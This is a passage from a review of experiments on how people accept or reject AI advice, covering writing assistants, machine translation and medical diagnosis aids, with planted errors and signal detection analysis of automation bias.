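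Participants' prior trust in similar systems also affected their acceptance bias, but according to the thesis, it affected their performance less than Zijlstra had expected from earlier research. Perceived self-efficacy, people's belief in their own ability at the task, had no detectable effect on acceptance bias. Zijlstra suggests that it may matter more when the aid's advice is weak and people have to rely on their own skills.

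Self-efficacy may also change too quickly for one measurement at the start to capture. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) asked 302 people to write an essay with a language model. After each exchange, participants rated their trust in the model and their confidence that they could do the task alone. Over the session, trust generally rose while confidence fell. Those whose confidence fell were more likely to ask the model to edit their text directly. Park and colleagues planted no errors, so their results do not show whether less confident writers also accepted more wrong advice.

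Zijlstra and Payne's participants had some awareness of their own performance and were more confident in their correct answers than in their incorrect ones, but they were overconfident overall. In the thesis, this overconfidence was stronger when people estimated their chance of success during the task than when they estimated afterwards how many answers they had got right. People with the more reliable aid were also more confident when they accepted its advice than when they rejected it. However, participants underused a highly reliable aid and would have scored better by accepting more of its advice.

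### Everyday use of a spell-checker

An hour-long experiment cannot show how years of using a checker affect a person's spelling, so Wei and Nishimoto (2026), in *Differences in Individual Metacognitive Awareness Make Cognitive Offloading Tools a Double-Edged Sword*, asked 88 native English speakers whether they used spell-checking tools in their daily work or studies. Participants then listened to 50 sentences and typed the missing word in each without a checker. Red underlines then marked their mistakes, and participants could click on one to see the correct spelling. A few minutes later, they took the same test again.

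Wei and Nishimoto measured awareness as the share of a person's original mistakes that they both looked up and corrected in the second test, and split participants at the median. Among people with high awareness, those who used spell-checkers in daily life made 1.70 errors in the second test and those who did not made 1.04, a difference that chance could explain. Among people with low awareness, spell-checker users made 7.74 errors and non-users made 3.00.

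Wei and Nishimoto suggest that people who pay little attention to their spelling mistakes may click "accept" without learning anything from the correction. But their study does not establish that spell-checkers damage these people's spelling. They did not assign anyone to use a checker, and they acknowledge that poor spellers may be more likely to use one. Their comparison of the four groups did not adjust for scores on the first test, and the statistical evidence that the gap depended on awareness was borderline (p = .050).

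The measure of awareness is also flawed, because anyone who failed to correct mistakes in the second test received a low awareness score for those failures, so the low group was bound to do worse. The low group also looked up only 19% of their mistakes, compared with 98% in the high group. Some may have been unaware of how much they had to learn, but others may have been paid online participants who wanted to finish quickly. The red underlines were always right, so the study did not directly test how people respond to wrong advice.

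### Planted errors in language-model assistants

A language model can produce a different suggestion each time, which makes its mistakes harder to plan. *Beyond the Chat* (2023) dealt with this by giving a model two sets of instructions, one normal and one telling it to introduce subtle factual errors. The system alternated between them so that about half of its suggested edits would be inaccurate. The researchers checked by hand that the error-producing instructions worked. This method gave them less control than choosing each false flag in advance, but participants could ask the system for whatever they wanted.

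*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gave people five tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft, and planted errors in three of the tasks. Participants generally judged the work with errors less accurately than the work without them. This is consistent with a tendency to accept the AI's work, since someone who approved every draft without reading it would be right about the two sound drafts and wrong about the three flawed ones.

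Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested whether people catch more errors if they understand how an assistant works. They recruited 48 people who knew little about AI writing tools and asked them to write a cover letter under time pressure. The assistant suggested next sentences, some with planted spelling or grammar mistakes. The experiment compared a video that explained only how to use the assistant with one that also explained how it worked.

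Rismani and colleagues expected the fuller explanation to make people more careful. In a pilot with eight people, 11% of the suggestions they accepted after the fuller explanation contained errors, compared with 22% after the basic one. But in the main experiment, people who had seen the fuller explanation tended to accept more flawed suggestions, and their letters contained more grammatical errors, although they found the assistant easier to use. The researchers think that understanding the system may have led people to trust it too much. The reversal is a reason for caution about any result from such small groups, but there is no sign here that explaining the technology is enough to make people check its output.

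Most of these experiments used a text that the participants had no stake in, such as someone else's business letter. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) used students' own work. In a data science class at a US university, students spent 20 minutes writing a proposal for a data analysis. The language model GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions, four of them deliberately flawed. One recommended a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended an irrelevant data source, one misinterpreted what the results would mean, and one moved the main hypothesis after a long stretch of background.

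Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion for improving a proposal accepted 81% of the sound ones and 65% of the flawed ones. In signal detection terms, those averages imply a d′ of about 0.5, so the students could tell the two apart, but not well. The criterion is about −0.6, a clear leaning towards acceptance. Berger and colleagues found an equally strong leaning towards rejection among people who had already given their own answer. The students may have leaned towards acceptance because they had no prior opinion to defend.

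Because half of the suggestions were flawed, about 45% of those the students accepted were bad. The share would be much lower with an assistant that was usually right. The instructors had not told students to be critical of the suggestions, so students who expected the usual quality had some reason to accept most of them. Some flaws were also easier to detect than others. A student could look up a reference and find that it did not exist, but would need to know some statistics to see that a result had been misinterpreted.

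## Experiments with people who cannot read one side of a translation

People who use translation software often cannot read one of the two texts at all, so translation comes closest to the case in which d′ is zero. In the earlier studies, the data science students could have looked up the fictitious references in their AI suggestions, and the people who edited the business letter could read all of it.

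Ki and colleagues put participants in the position of the sender, who cannot judge even how well the translation reads. In most other experiments, participants receive the message and can at least notice whether it reads well, makes sense and fits the situation.

### What a reader can tell without the original

Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021), in *Machine Translation Believability*, call a translation believable if someone who hasn't understood the original thinks the meaning probably matches. They asked 63 professional translators to judge 1,976 short passages from TED talks, machine-translated into English from Arabic, Farsi and Korean versions. The translators rated fluency and believability from the English alone, then rated adequacy with the Arabic, Farsi or Korean text beside it. A passage counted as fluent, believable or adequate if it scored above the raters' own averages.

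A speaker who had lost most of his films in a fire said of one that survived, "'Sputnik' was downtown, the negative. It wasn't touched." One translation turned this into "'putnik' was an interactive film", which is wrong but believable. Another began "spaghetti, the nigerian was in the middle of the city", which is obviously wrong.

The translators believed 93% of the fluent passages and 10% of the disfluent ones. They also believed about 22% of the inadequate passages and, as the other published figures imply, about 83% of the adequate ones, for a d′ of about 1.7. This is much better than the data science students did with suggestions in their own language. But the software was fairly weak, and much of its incorrect output was nonsense.

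Professional readers who have the whole document may do better still. For *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Picinini and Castilho (2025) asked four translators to mark errors in travel reviews and help pages that software had translated from English into Brazilian Portuguese. The translators worked first from the Portuguese alone and a week later with the English. Picinini and Castilho classed 325 of the 333 reported errors, or about 98%, as detectable without the English. In a review of the Great Wall of China, for example, the software had used three different Portuguese words for "wall", including the one for the wall of a room.

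Readers do not always notice the errors they could detect. In one set of texts, one translator marked 46 errors without the English and another marked 6. The second translator found 17 once the English was available. Readers also have trouble working out what a faulty sentence should have said. In an older experiment, reported in *On the correctness of machine translation* (Koponen and Salmi, 2015), people edited Finnish machine translations without the English originals. They recovered the right meaning in about half of the sentences they changed.

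All of these readers were looking for mistakes, and they relied on bad translations often reading badly. As software improves, that clue becomes less useful, because nonsense becomes rarer and a larger share of the remaining errors are in fluent prose. In fiction, more fluent translations may even be slightly less faithful. Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, analysed 130,486 translated paragraphs from 106 novels. Paragraphs that read more like original writing tended to score lower for faithfulness to the source, in both human and Google Translate versions. The pattern was weaker, and often not significant, for the newer system TranslateGemma. Software produced both scores, so the study does not show how readers would have judged the paragraphs.

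### How errors affect trust

Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, ran a pilot study on which errors make people lose trust in a translation system. They showed 89 people in the United States five machine-translated news passages. The participants rated their trust in each translation and in the system, then read a human translation of the same passage and rated both again. Everyone saw the same machine translations except the fourth, which was good for one group, badly written for another and fluent but misleading for the third.

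In Martindale and Carpuat's experiment, average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after a badly written translation and recovered after a good one. After a misleading translation, it fell by only 0.21, and this group did not differ significantly from the one that had seen a good translation. People did not lower their opinion of the misleading translation even after reading the human version. Martindale and Carpuat had expected the misleading translation to reduce trust the most, because its readers would find out that it had misled them.

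The pilot used only one example of each error. About half of the otherwise attentive readers misunderstood the badly written passage, so they may have objected more to its uselessness than to its style. Martindale and Carpuat also did not check whether readers noticed that the human translation had a different meaning. If readers missed the contradiction, the result shows how hard such errors are to notice, even with the human translation on the next screen, but is weak evidence of whether people would forgive them.

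Some people act on a believable translation without asking anyone who knows the language. In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". According to Martindale and colleagues, the officers chose not to consult an Arabic speaker first.

### An experiment with museum visitors

Xiao and colleagues tested what people do with a faulty translation, rather than only asking how much they trust it. They recruited 452 visitors at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C., to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps and find something she had lost. In each of four rounds, visitors saw a Spanish message about where she had been, with an English translation. They rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, then chose which of two photographs showed the place and rated their confidence. Afterward,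 they learned whether they had chosen correctly.

The first and last translations were right and the middle two were wrong. Xiao and colleagues randomly assigned each visitor to one of three kinds of error:

- a fluency error that did not affect which photograph was right, such as "I looked at the children's bros in the library room", where the Spanish has "libros" (books)
- an adequacy error that still led to the right photograph
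- an adequacy error that led to the wrong photograph.

One Spanish message was "Había varias pantallas chicas", meaning "There were several small screens". "Chicas" can mean "small", but it is also the ordinary word for "girls". The English translation was "There were several girls in glasses". One photograph showed framed screens on a light blue wall, and the other showed an audience watching a large screen with a smiling girl in glasses on it. The English clearly describes the second photograph, but the first is correct.

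Someone who knows no Spanish has no reason to choose the framed screens. Someone who knows a little may recognise "chicas" as "girls" and become surer of the wrong answer, just as a half-remembered rule about the -s made "pays" look right. Only a reader who knows that "pantallas" means "screens" has a good chance of catching the mistake.

Other visitors saw nearly the same message and the same mistranslation with different photographs. For them, the correct photograph showed a globe with screens of women in glasses, so the bad translation led to the right answer. This let Xiao and colleagues separate the effect of a wrong meaning from the effect of its consequences.

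The results depended on how much Spanish the participants knew. In this table, "noticed" means a group rated the faulty translations significantly lower than the correct ones.

| Knowledge of Spanish | Visitors | Noticed bad English | Noticed wrong meaning | Chose less accurately when the error pointed to the wrong photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
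| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |

Visitors who knew some Spanish noticed the bad English but not the wrong meanings. The misleading errors reduced their accuracy, just as they did for visitors who knew no Spanish.

Visitors with no Spanish oddly did not notice even the bad English, although native English speakers had noticed it when Xiao and colleagues tested the materials. Only about 21 of these visitors would have seen fluency errors, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Alternatively, people may hesitate to call a translation wrong when they cannot say what it should have been. The high-proficiency group was even smaller, with about 12 people for each kind of error, so its unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that fluent readers are immune.

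Visitors who knew more Spanish were more confident in their choices overall. But confidence did not fall detectably when the translation was wrong, whatever their level of Spanish. A developer who asked users how sure they felt would therefore have learned little about which translations had misled them.

### Why people used translations they could not assess

Xiao and colleagues conclude that people without good Spanish relied on bad translations because they could not assess them and did not know what else to do, not because they firmly believed the translations were correct. If so, this was not automation bias, and a warning alone would do little to change it.

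The visitors' accounts of how they judged the translations give this explanation some support. Those who had seen errors that led to the wrong photograph were more likely to say they had compared the Spanish with the English. They had apparently started looking for a way to check, but the comparison did not work without good Spanish.

The evidence is indirect, however. Visitors rated their confidence in the photograph they chose, not their belief in the translation. They also had to choose a photograph, and even those who distrusted the English had nothing better to base their choice on. In real life, people can sometimes put off a decision or ask a bilingual friend, and the experiment does not show how many would.

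Comparing the texts can occasionally help someone who does not know the language. In another message, the character was at the front of the "auditorio", which was translated as "classroom". An English speaker might guess that "auditorio" means "auditorium" and suspect an error. But the same method would make "history" look like a good translation of "historia" in the message about a story coming to life.

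After the task, visitors rated how willing they would be to use the translator again, on a five-point scale. The average was 2.81 for those who had seen bad English, 2.90 for those whose translations had errors that pointed to the wrong photograph, and 3.00 for those whose translations had harmless errors in meaning. The differences are small, but the group that gave the highest rating had received wrong translations without any sign that they were wrong. Outside the museum, nobody tells users after each message whether they have understood it, so many more of them would have no sign that a translation was wrong.

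The visitors had little at stake and had volunteered for a study about language. Xiao and colleagues think the visitors may have examined the translations more carefully than typical users would.

Even people who can read both texts may fail to notice what a translation has lost. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) told 306 people that a system had translated English passages into Chinese and back, so participants had two English texts to compare. The researchers had actually prepared the results in advance. One version was an easy-to-read paraphrase by ChatGPT, and in the other a researcher had restored much of the lost content.

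For simple stories, people rated the more faithful version higher. For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, they rated the two about equally, although the easy version shared only 14% of its content words with the original and the faithful one shared 45%. People gave only a single rating for overall quality, so they may have noticed the losses and still preferred the easier text. Mao and colleagues also collected ratings of the two versions at different times and did not randomly assign people to them. In backtranslation, users compare their original with a version that software has translated back into their own language. If the result holds, it is a problem for this method, especially when the text is difficult.

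### Learning where the software fails

A person who can't check individual translations might still learn what kinds of text the software translates badly. Han, Balepur and colleagues tested this with a game in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). They gave 45 people 16 short passages of spoken French, each with an English machine translation and a question about its content. For each sentence, the player could accept the translation or request a professional one. A separate AI system then answered the question from the resulting English text, so players could not rely on general knowledge.

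A correct answer was worth 12 points, minus a share for each sentence the player had sent for retranslation. In a four-sentence passage, each request took 3 points off the reward, so four requests reduced it to nothing. A player who missed the error that made the system answer wrongly lost 6 points. Han and colleagues chose 11 passages with such errors and 5 without.

The players averaged 45 points. If every passage had four sentences and at most one harmful error, accepting everything would earn 5 × 12 − 11 × 6 = −6 points. Retranslating everything would earn 0, and perfect choices would earn 5 × 12 + 11 × 9 = 159.

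| Knowledge of French | Players | Change in reward with each question | Average final score | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 13 | −0.002 | 38.5 | 64% |
| Intermediate | 18 | +0.196 | 40.5 | 68% |
| Fluent | 14 | +0.163 | 57.0 | 70% |

By the last question, the trend for intermediate players was about 3 points higher than at the start, while the trend for basic players was flat. Basic players got somewhat more questions right as the game went on, but by requesting more retranslations, which used up the extra reward. They had become more cautious without getting better at finding the errors, which in signal detection terms looks like a change in acceptance bias without a gain in discrimination.

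The basic players still did much better than they would have by accepting everything, which would have produced correct answers to only 5 of the 16 questions. They may have noticed some errors, but a player could also earn about 9 points a question without understanding any French, by working out from the English which sentence contained the answer and sending that one for retranslation every time.

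Han and colleagues sorted players into three groups partly by their self-reported French and partly by how closely their ratings of translations matched an automatic measure. Since the sorting already took skill at judging translations into account, the differences between the groups in the game are less surprising. The fluent players may also have improved less than the intermediate players because they started from a higher level.

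Players learned most easily from incomplete or unnatural English and from words the software had misheard. They had the most trouble using the topic as a clue, even though the software translated passages about sport worse than passages about science.

### Transcripts and error highlights

Han and colleagues also gave some players one of two aids. One was the software's transcript of the spoken French, and the other highlighted likely errors in the English.

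| Aid | Players | Average final score | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 46.9 | 65% |
| Transcript | 15 | 49.8 | 68% |
| Error highlights | 15 | 38.5 | 70% |

Players with highlights got the most questions right but had the lowest scores, because they often requested a retranslation of anything highlighted. Han and colleagues describe this as over-reliance. The players relied too much on the highlighting, so they rejected translations that were good enough. Their behaviour might be sensible if a wrong translation would do serious harm and retranslation were easy, but it taught them little about where the software fails.

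The highlights were also better than most users could expect, because the software that produced them could compare the translation with the correct English. An ordinary quality estimation tool has no correct version to compare against, so it would probably flag more correct text and miss more errors.

Transcripts helped intermediate players most. Their average score was 56.7 with a transcript and 30.0 with no aid, a statistically significant difference. Basic players scored slightly lower with transcripts than without, 34.0 against 39.6, perhaps because they could barely read the French. Fluent players also did worse with transcripts, and Han and colleagues suggest that having a transcript made them listen less carefully to the audio.

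Each of these comparisons involves only four to seven people per group, so one or two unusual players could have changed an average a lot. The difference in learning between basic players and the rest comes from larger but still small groups. The game also provides no direct evidence about people who know no French.

### What people do when a message looks wrong

In 19 role-played chats, Robertson and Díaz observed how often people asked what a strange message meant. Google Translate converted the messages between English and Spanish, Farsi, Tagalog or Igbo. In each chat, one person wrote in English as a landlord, client or parent, and the other wrote in the other language as a tenant, cleaner or nanny. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed both people and showed them the original messages.

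Of the 628 messages, 236 caused some confusion or misunderstanding, or needed correction when participants saw the originals. When people could tell that something was wrong, they most often ignored the part they did not understand. Robertson and Díaz counted 60 cases of this, 21 of guessing the meaning, and only 20 of asking for clarification. These counts are rough because they depend on what people mentioned in the interviews.

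Ignoring a confusing phrase was often reasonable, since people could fix a roof or arrange a meeting without understanding every word. But the sender usually took any relevant reply as a sign that the other person had understood. One participant received a message that seemed to say roofs could not be used on Sundays, and replied by asking when the work could start. In another chat, an Igbo speaker wished the other person a good time, which the software translated as "I have a night time". The English speaker took this to mean that the Igbo speaker was available at night, and neither discovered the mistake during the conversation.

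Rephrasing a message caused other problems. An English speaker playing a client kept simplifying a polite request to have a building cleaned, because the other person did not seem to understand, until it became an order. The speaker could see how blunt the English had become but could not tell whether the translation had improved.

People also blamed each other for the software's mistakes. When an Igbo-speaking tenant asked when someone could come to fix the ceiling, the English version began "Please hurry up". The person playing the landlord had recognised earlier errors as the software's because some words stayed in Igbo or the English made no sense. This sentence was fluent, so the landlord thought the tenant was being rude. A fluent error can therefore lower the reader's opinion of the writer without reducing trust in the software.

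The conversations are from 2021, and current software would probably make fewer obvious mistakes, particularly in Igbo. On the other hand, every pair included at least one person who knew both languages and could sometimes work out what a clumsy literal translation had meant. People who knew only one language would have found that harder.

None of these strategies helps if nobody suspects a problem. In one chat, a parent wrote that a child had a cashew allergy and asked whether the nanny had been trained to use an adrenaline injector. The person playing the nanny understood from the Igbo translation that the child was stubborn, and replied, "I can handle them." The parent took this to mean that the nanny could deal with a severe allergic reaction, and moved on. The Igbo speaker said at the start of the interview that he had understood everything, and he learned otherwise only when he saw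 the transcript.

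## Experiments with wrong medical advice given to clinicians and to the public

A doctor who gets a wrong diagnosis from an AI can usually check it against a scan, blood results or the patient, while a patient who asks a chatbot the same question has only its answer. Experiments on clinicians can therefore show how well partial skill protects against wrong advice. Experiments on the public are closer to the case of the sender who cannot read Spanish.

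### How far expertise protects doctors who read scans

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 265 physicians in the United States and Canada eight chest X-rays with short case histories. The group included 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often looked at chest X-rays but had less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was accurate in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

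The published figures imply these results for the two cases with wrong advice:

| Diagnoses in the two cases | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 28% | 42% |
| One wrong | 44% | 41% |
| Both right | 28% | 17% |

When the advice was wrong, radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis in about half of cases and the other physicians in about 62%. With accurate advice, the radiologists' accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher and the other physicians' about 38 points higher. No group worked without advice, and some X-rays were hard to read whatever the advice, so it is unclear how many of the mistakes the wrong advice caused. Wrong advice was most harmful in areas where doctors already tend to overlook disease, such as behind the heart and at the top of the lungs.

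The radiologists' ratings of the advice suggest that they noticed more of the errors in it than their diagnoses show. When the advice was wrong, their quality ratings fell two and a half times as far as the other physicians' did. They also rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the label had no detectable effect on their diagnoses. This fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance, since the radiologists expressed less trust in the AI but relied on it just as much. In a later randomised study, *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice* (2026), internal medicine doctors rated specialist advice equally highly and adopted it at nearly the same rate whether they thought it came from an AI or a person.

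In both groups studied by Gaube and colleagues, physicians were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones. The museum visitors' confidence did not fall detectably when a translation was wrong. The physicians apparently had some sense that something was wrong, but they often made the mistake anyway.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. Each rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Every mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

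In this table, the last column combines the published averages for a set with 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones.

| Experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. User A in the earlier worked example, who accepts four in five suggestions and cannot tell right ones from wrong ones, would produce the same pattern. The radiologists were probably a little more discerning than that, because the scale has several categories and some of their wrong ratings may have been their own mistakes rather than copies of the suggestion.

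The suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 mammograms (70%), so the two less experienced groups would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion. The very experienced radiologists scored only slightly above 70%. Inexperienced readers were also more easily swayed by suggestions that put a mammogram in too high a category, a mistake that can send a healthy woman for further tests.

*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the ten correct suggestions at the start were there to make the system credible, and that the study measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not to a product that hospitals use. A real product might make different mistakes, and radiologists might learn to recognize them.

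### When the software misses a cancer

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study, published in July 2026, in which Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham used real mistakes made by a commercial AI product. Ten people who read screening mammograms examined 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with the AI, which marked suspicious areas and gave each a score out of 100. The researchers chose the cases to include many of the AI's mistakes. It had missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked healthy tissue in another 14.

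When the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. These misses were omission errors, like those the stronger writers made in the business letter.

When the AI wrongly marked healthy women's mammograms, readers were right more often with it (39% of the time) than without it (21%). In one such case, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area without the AI, but only two did so with it. The AI had shown three marks there, with scores of 35, 35 and 10, and such low scores may have reassured readers. The two results together could also mean that readers became more inclined to call any mammogram normal, which would be a change in acceptance bias and not in their ability to see cancers. Everyone read the cases without AI first, so the order may also have affected the results.

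Cameras tracked where the readers looked. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations a second, compared with 0.47 without the AI, and each fixation was slightly shorter. These changes are small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. The eye-tracking data cannot confirm or rule this out, because they are averages for a whole image and do not show how long anyone looked at the tumour. Alberdi and colleagues proposed the same explanation for strong writers who left "role-out" uncorrected.

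Chen and colleagues suggest that developers should prioritize reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false flags. The usual score for grammar checkers instead penalizes false flags more than missed errors. The difference makes sense, since a missed cancer does far more harm than a missed preposition error, and a radiologist can judge a false flag better than a language learner can. But extra flags take time. Readers spent a median of 25 seconds on a case with no marks and 34 seconds on one with four or more.

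### Systematically biased advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) compared wrong advice with no advice for the same clinicians in a single session, which none of the studies above did. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians reviewed descriptions, test results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

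Each clinician assessed two patients without AI and six with it. The predictions came from a standard model for three of the six, and from a model with a systematic bias, meaning it went wrong in a consistent way, for the other three. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

| Advice | Accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
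|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

Clinicians did clearly worse with the biased model than on their own. Explanations reduced the harm by 2.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed clinicians that the biased models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

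By the break-even formula, if sound advice gives a benefit of 2.9 points and biased advice does 11.3 points of harm, a hospital would need the advice to be sound for very roughly 80% of patients before its clinicians gained on average. An average gain could still be unfair, because a model that works well for younger patients and badly for those over 80 would help the first group and harm the second.

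Explanations in words can also persuade people when they are wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews trials of AI in medicine, cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a suggested diagnosis, although a fair number of the explanations contained errors.

### Physicians with a flawed chatbot

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians who could choose whether to consult a chatbot, which gave reasons along with its diagnoses. The physicians, from several medical institutions in Pakistan, had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

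The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional references and read recommendations that ChatGPT-4o had produced for each case. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, the errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

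Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), sets out the scoring. Participants named up to three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely and proposed up to three next steps. They earned points at each stage, so someone with the wrong final diagnosis could still score fairly well for sensible reasoning.

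| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the sound cases, the effect per flawed case would be twice as large, at 28 points on the reasoning score and about 37 points on the top diagnosis. If the 30% who did not consult ChatGPT were also unaffected, the effect on those who did would be about 40 and 52 points. These estimates would be too high if physicians who noticed an error then stopped trusting the sound recommendations and did worse on those cases too.

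However, the difference between the groups could have come from physicians following the errors, from their lacking good advice, or both. In the flawed cases, one group received errors while the other received usually good advice, so a physician who spotted and ignored every error would still have had less help than a colleague in the other group.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* suggests how much that help may have raised scores. In this earlier trial, 58 AI-trained physicians in Pakistan completed a similar test. Those with a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Losing that benefit on half of the cases would lower scores by about 14 points, the difference that Qazi and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because the two trials' cases may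 have differed in difficulty, but it suggests that the flawed advice may have been about as bad as no advice rather than worse. Jabbour and colleagues provide firmer evidence that wrong advice can leave clinicians worse off than no advice.

Wrong advice still influenced the physicians after 20 hours of training. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it.

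### Mistakes that an AI made on its own

Errors that researchers write into advice may be easier or harder to spot than errors an AI makes by itself. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by using the AI's answers unaltered. They built a system called CORA, which searches guidelines and a textbook for relevant passages, answers a question and cites the passages it used. In this experiment, it used Llama-4 Scout, a language model that a clinic could run on its own computers.

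Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw CORA's answer and rated whether each cited passage supported it. They could then keep or change their own answer. Nobody told them that CORA would sometimes be wrong.

Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

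The measured harm depends heavily on the denominator. The 23 lost answers were 3% of all decisions and 4% of the answers that were right to begin with. But CORA gave wrong advice to a physician with a right answer only 48 times, and the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of those cases (35%). In the other six cases, the physician abandoned a right answer that CORA had agreed with. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites an older study in which clinicians abandoned a correct decision to follow a diagnostic system's wrong advice in 6% of cases. That figure seems to be a share of all cases, so it does not mean that clinicians resisted 94% of the wrong advice.

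Dermatologists switched to CORA's answer in 64% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right. Accepting 64% of right advice and 35% of wrong advice gives a d′ (the signal detection measure of how well people tell the two apart) of about 0.7. The d′ was close to zero for people who judged hotel reviews and about 0.4 in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets. The dermatologists could therefore tell good advice from bad somewhat better than most people in such experiments, though far from reliably.

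The citations had a strong association with what they did.

| The physician's view of the citations | Switched to right advice | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice | Implied d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) | 0.3 |
| None supported the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 1.0 |

Physicians had reason to give the citations some weight, because CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found a supporting passage, and 66% of the time otherwise. But once a physician thought a passage supported the answer, they found wrong advice almost as convincing as right advice. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage may be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that settles the question. The half-remembered grammar rule misled the language learner in a similar way.

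The numbers in the column for wrong advice are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already doubted their own answers may have read the passages more generously. Some of the improvement in accuracy may have come from thinking about each question a second time.

Despite the lost answers, the physicians would have done even better by deferring completely. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the physicians ended up right in 608, so adopting every answer would have meant 36 fewer mistakes. This does not justify adopting every answer in a clinic, because the researchers used only exam-style questions for which CORA had classified the evidence it found as sufficient. In a clinic, physicians have no list of possible answers to choose from,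 and the textbook does not cover some of their patients' problems.

### Members of the public

Unlike a dermatologist, most patients cannot form a view of a medical textbook passage. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked 300 people without medical expertise to judge answers to health questions. The questions came from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors reply to patients. The researchers had the language model GPT-3 answer 150 of them and asked four physicians to rate each answer as accurate, possibly accurate or inaccurate. From these ratings, the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low.

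In the first of three experiments, each with about 100 people, participants tried to tell whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer. They were right about half the time, as if guessing, but rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5. In the second experiment, participants said what they thought of the answers without being told anything about the source.

| Rating | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
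|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Understood the answer (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |

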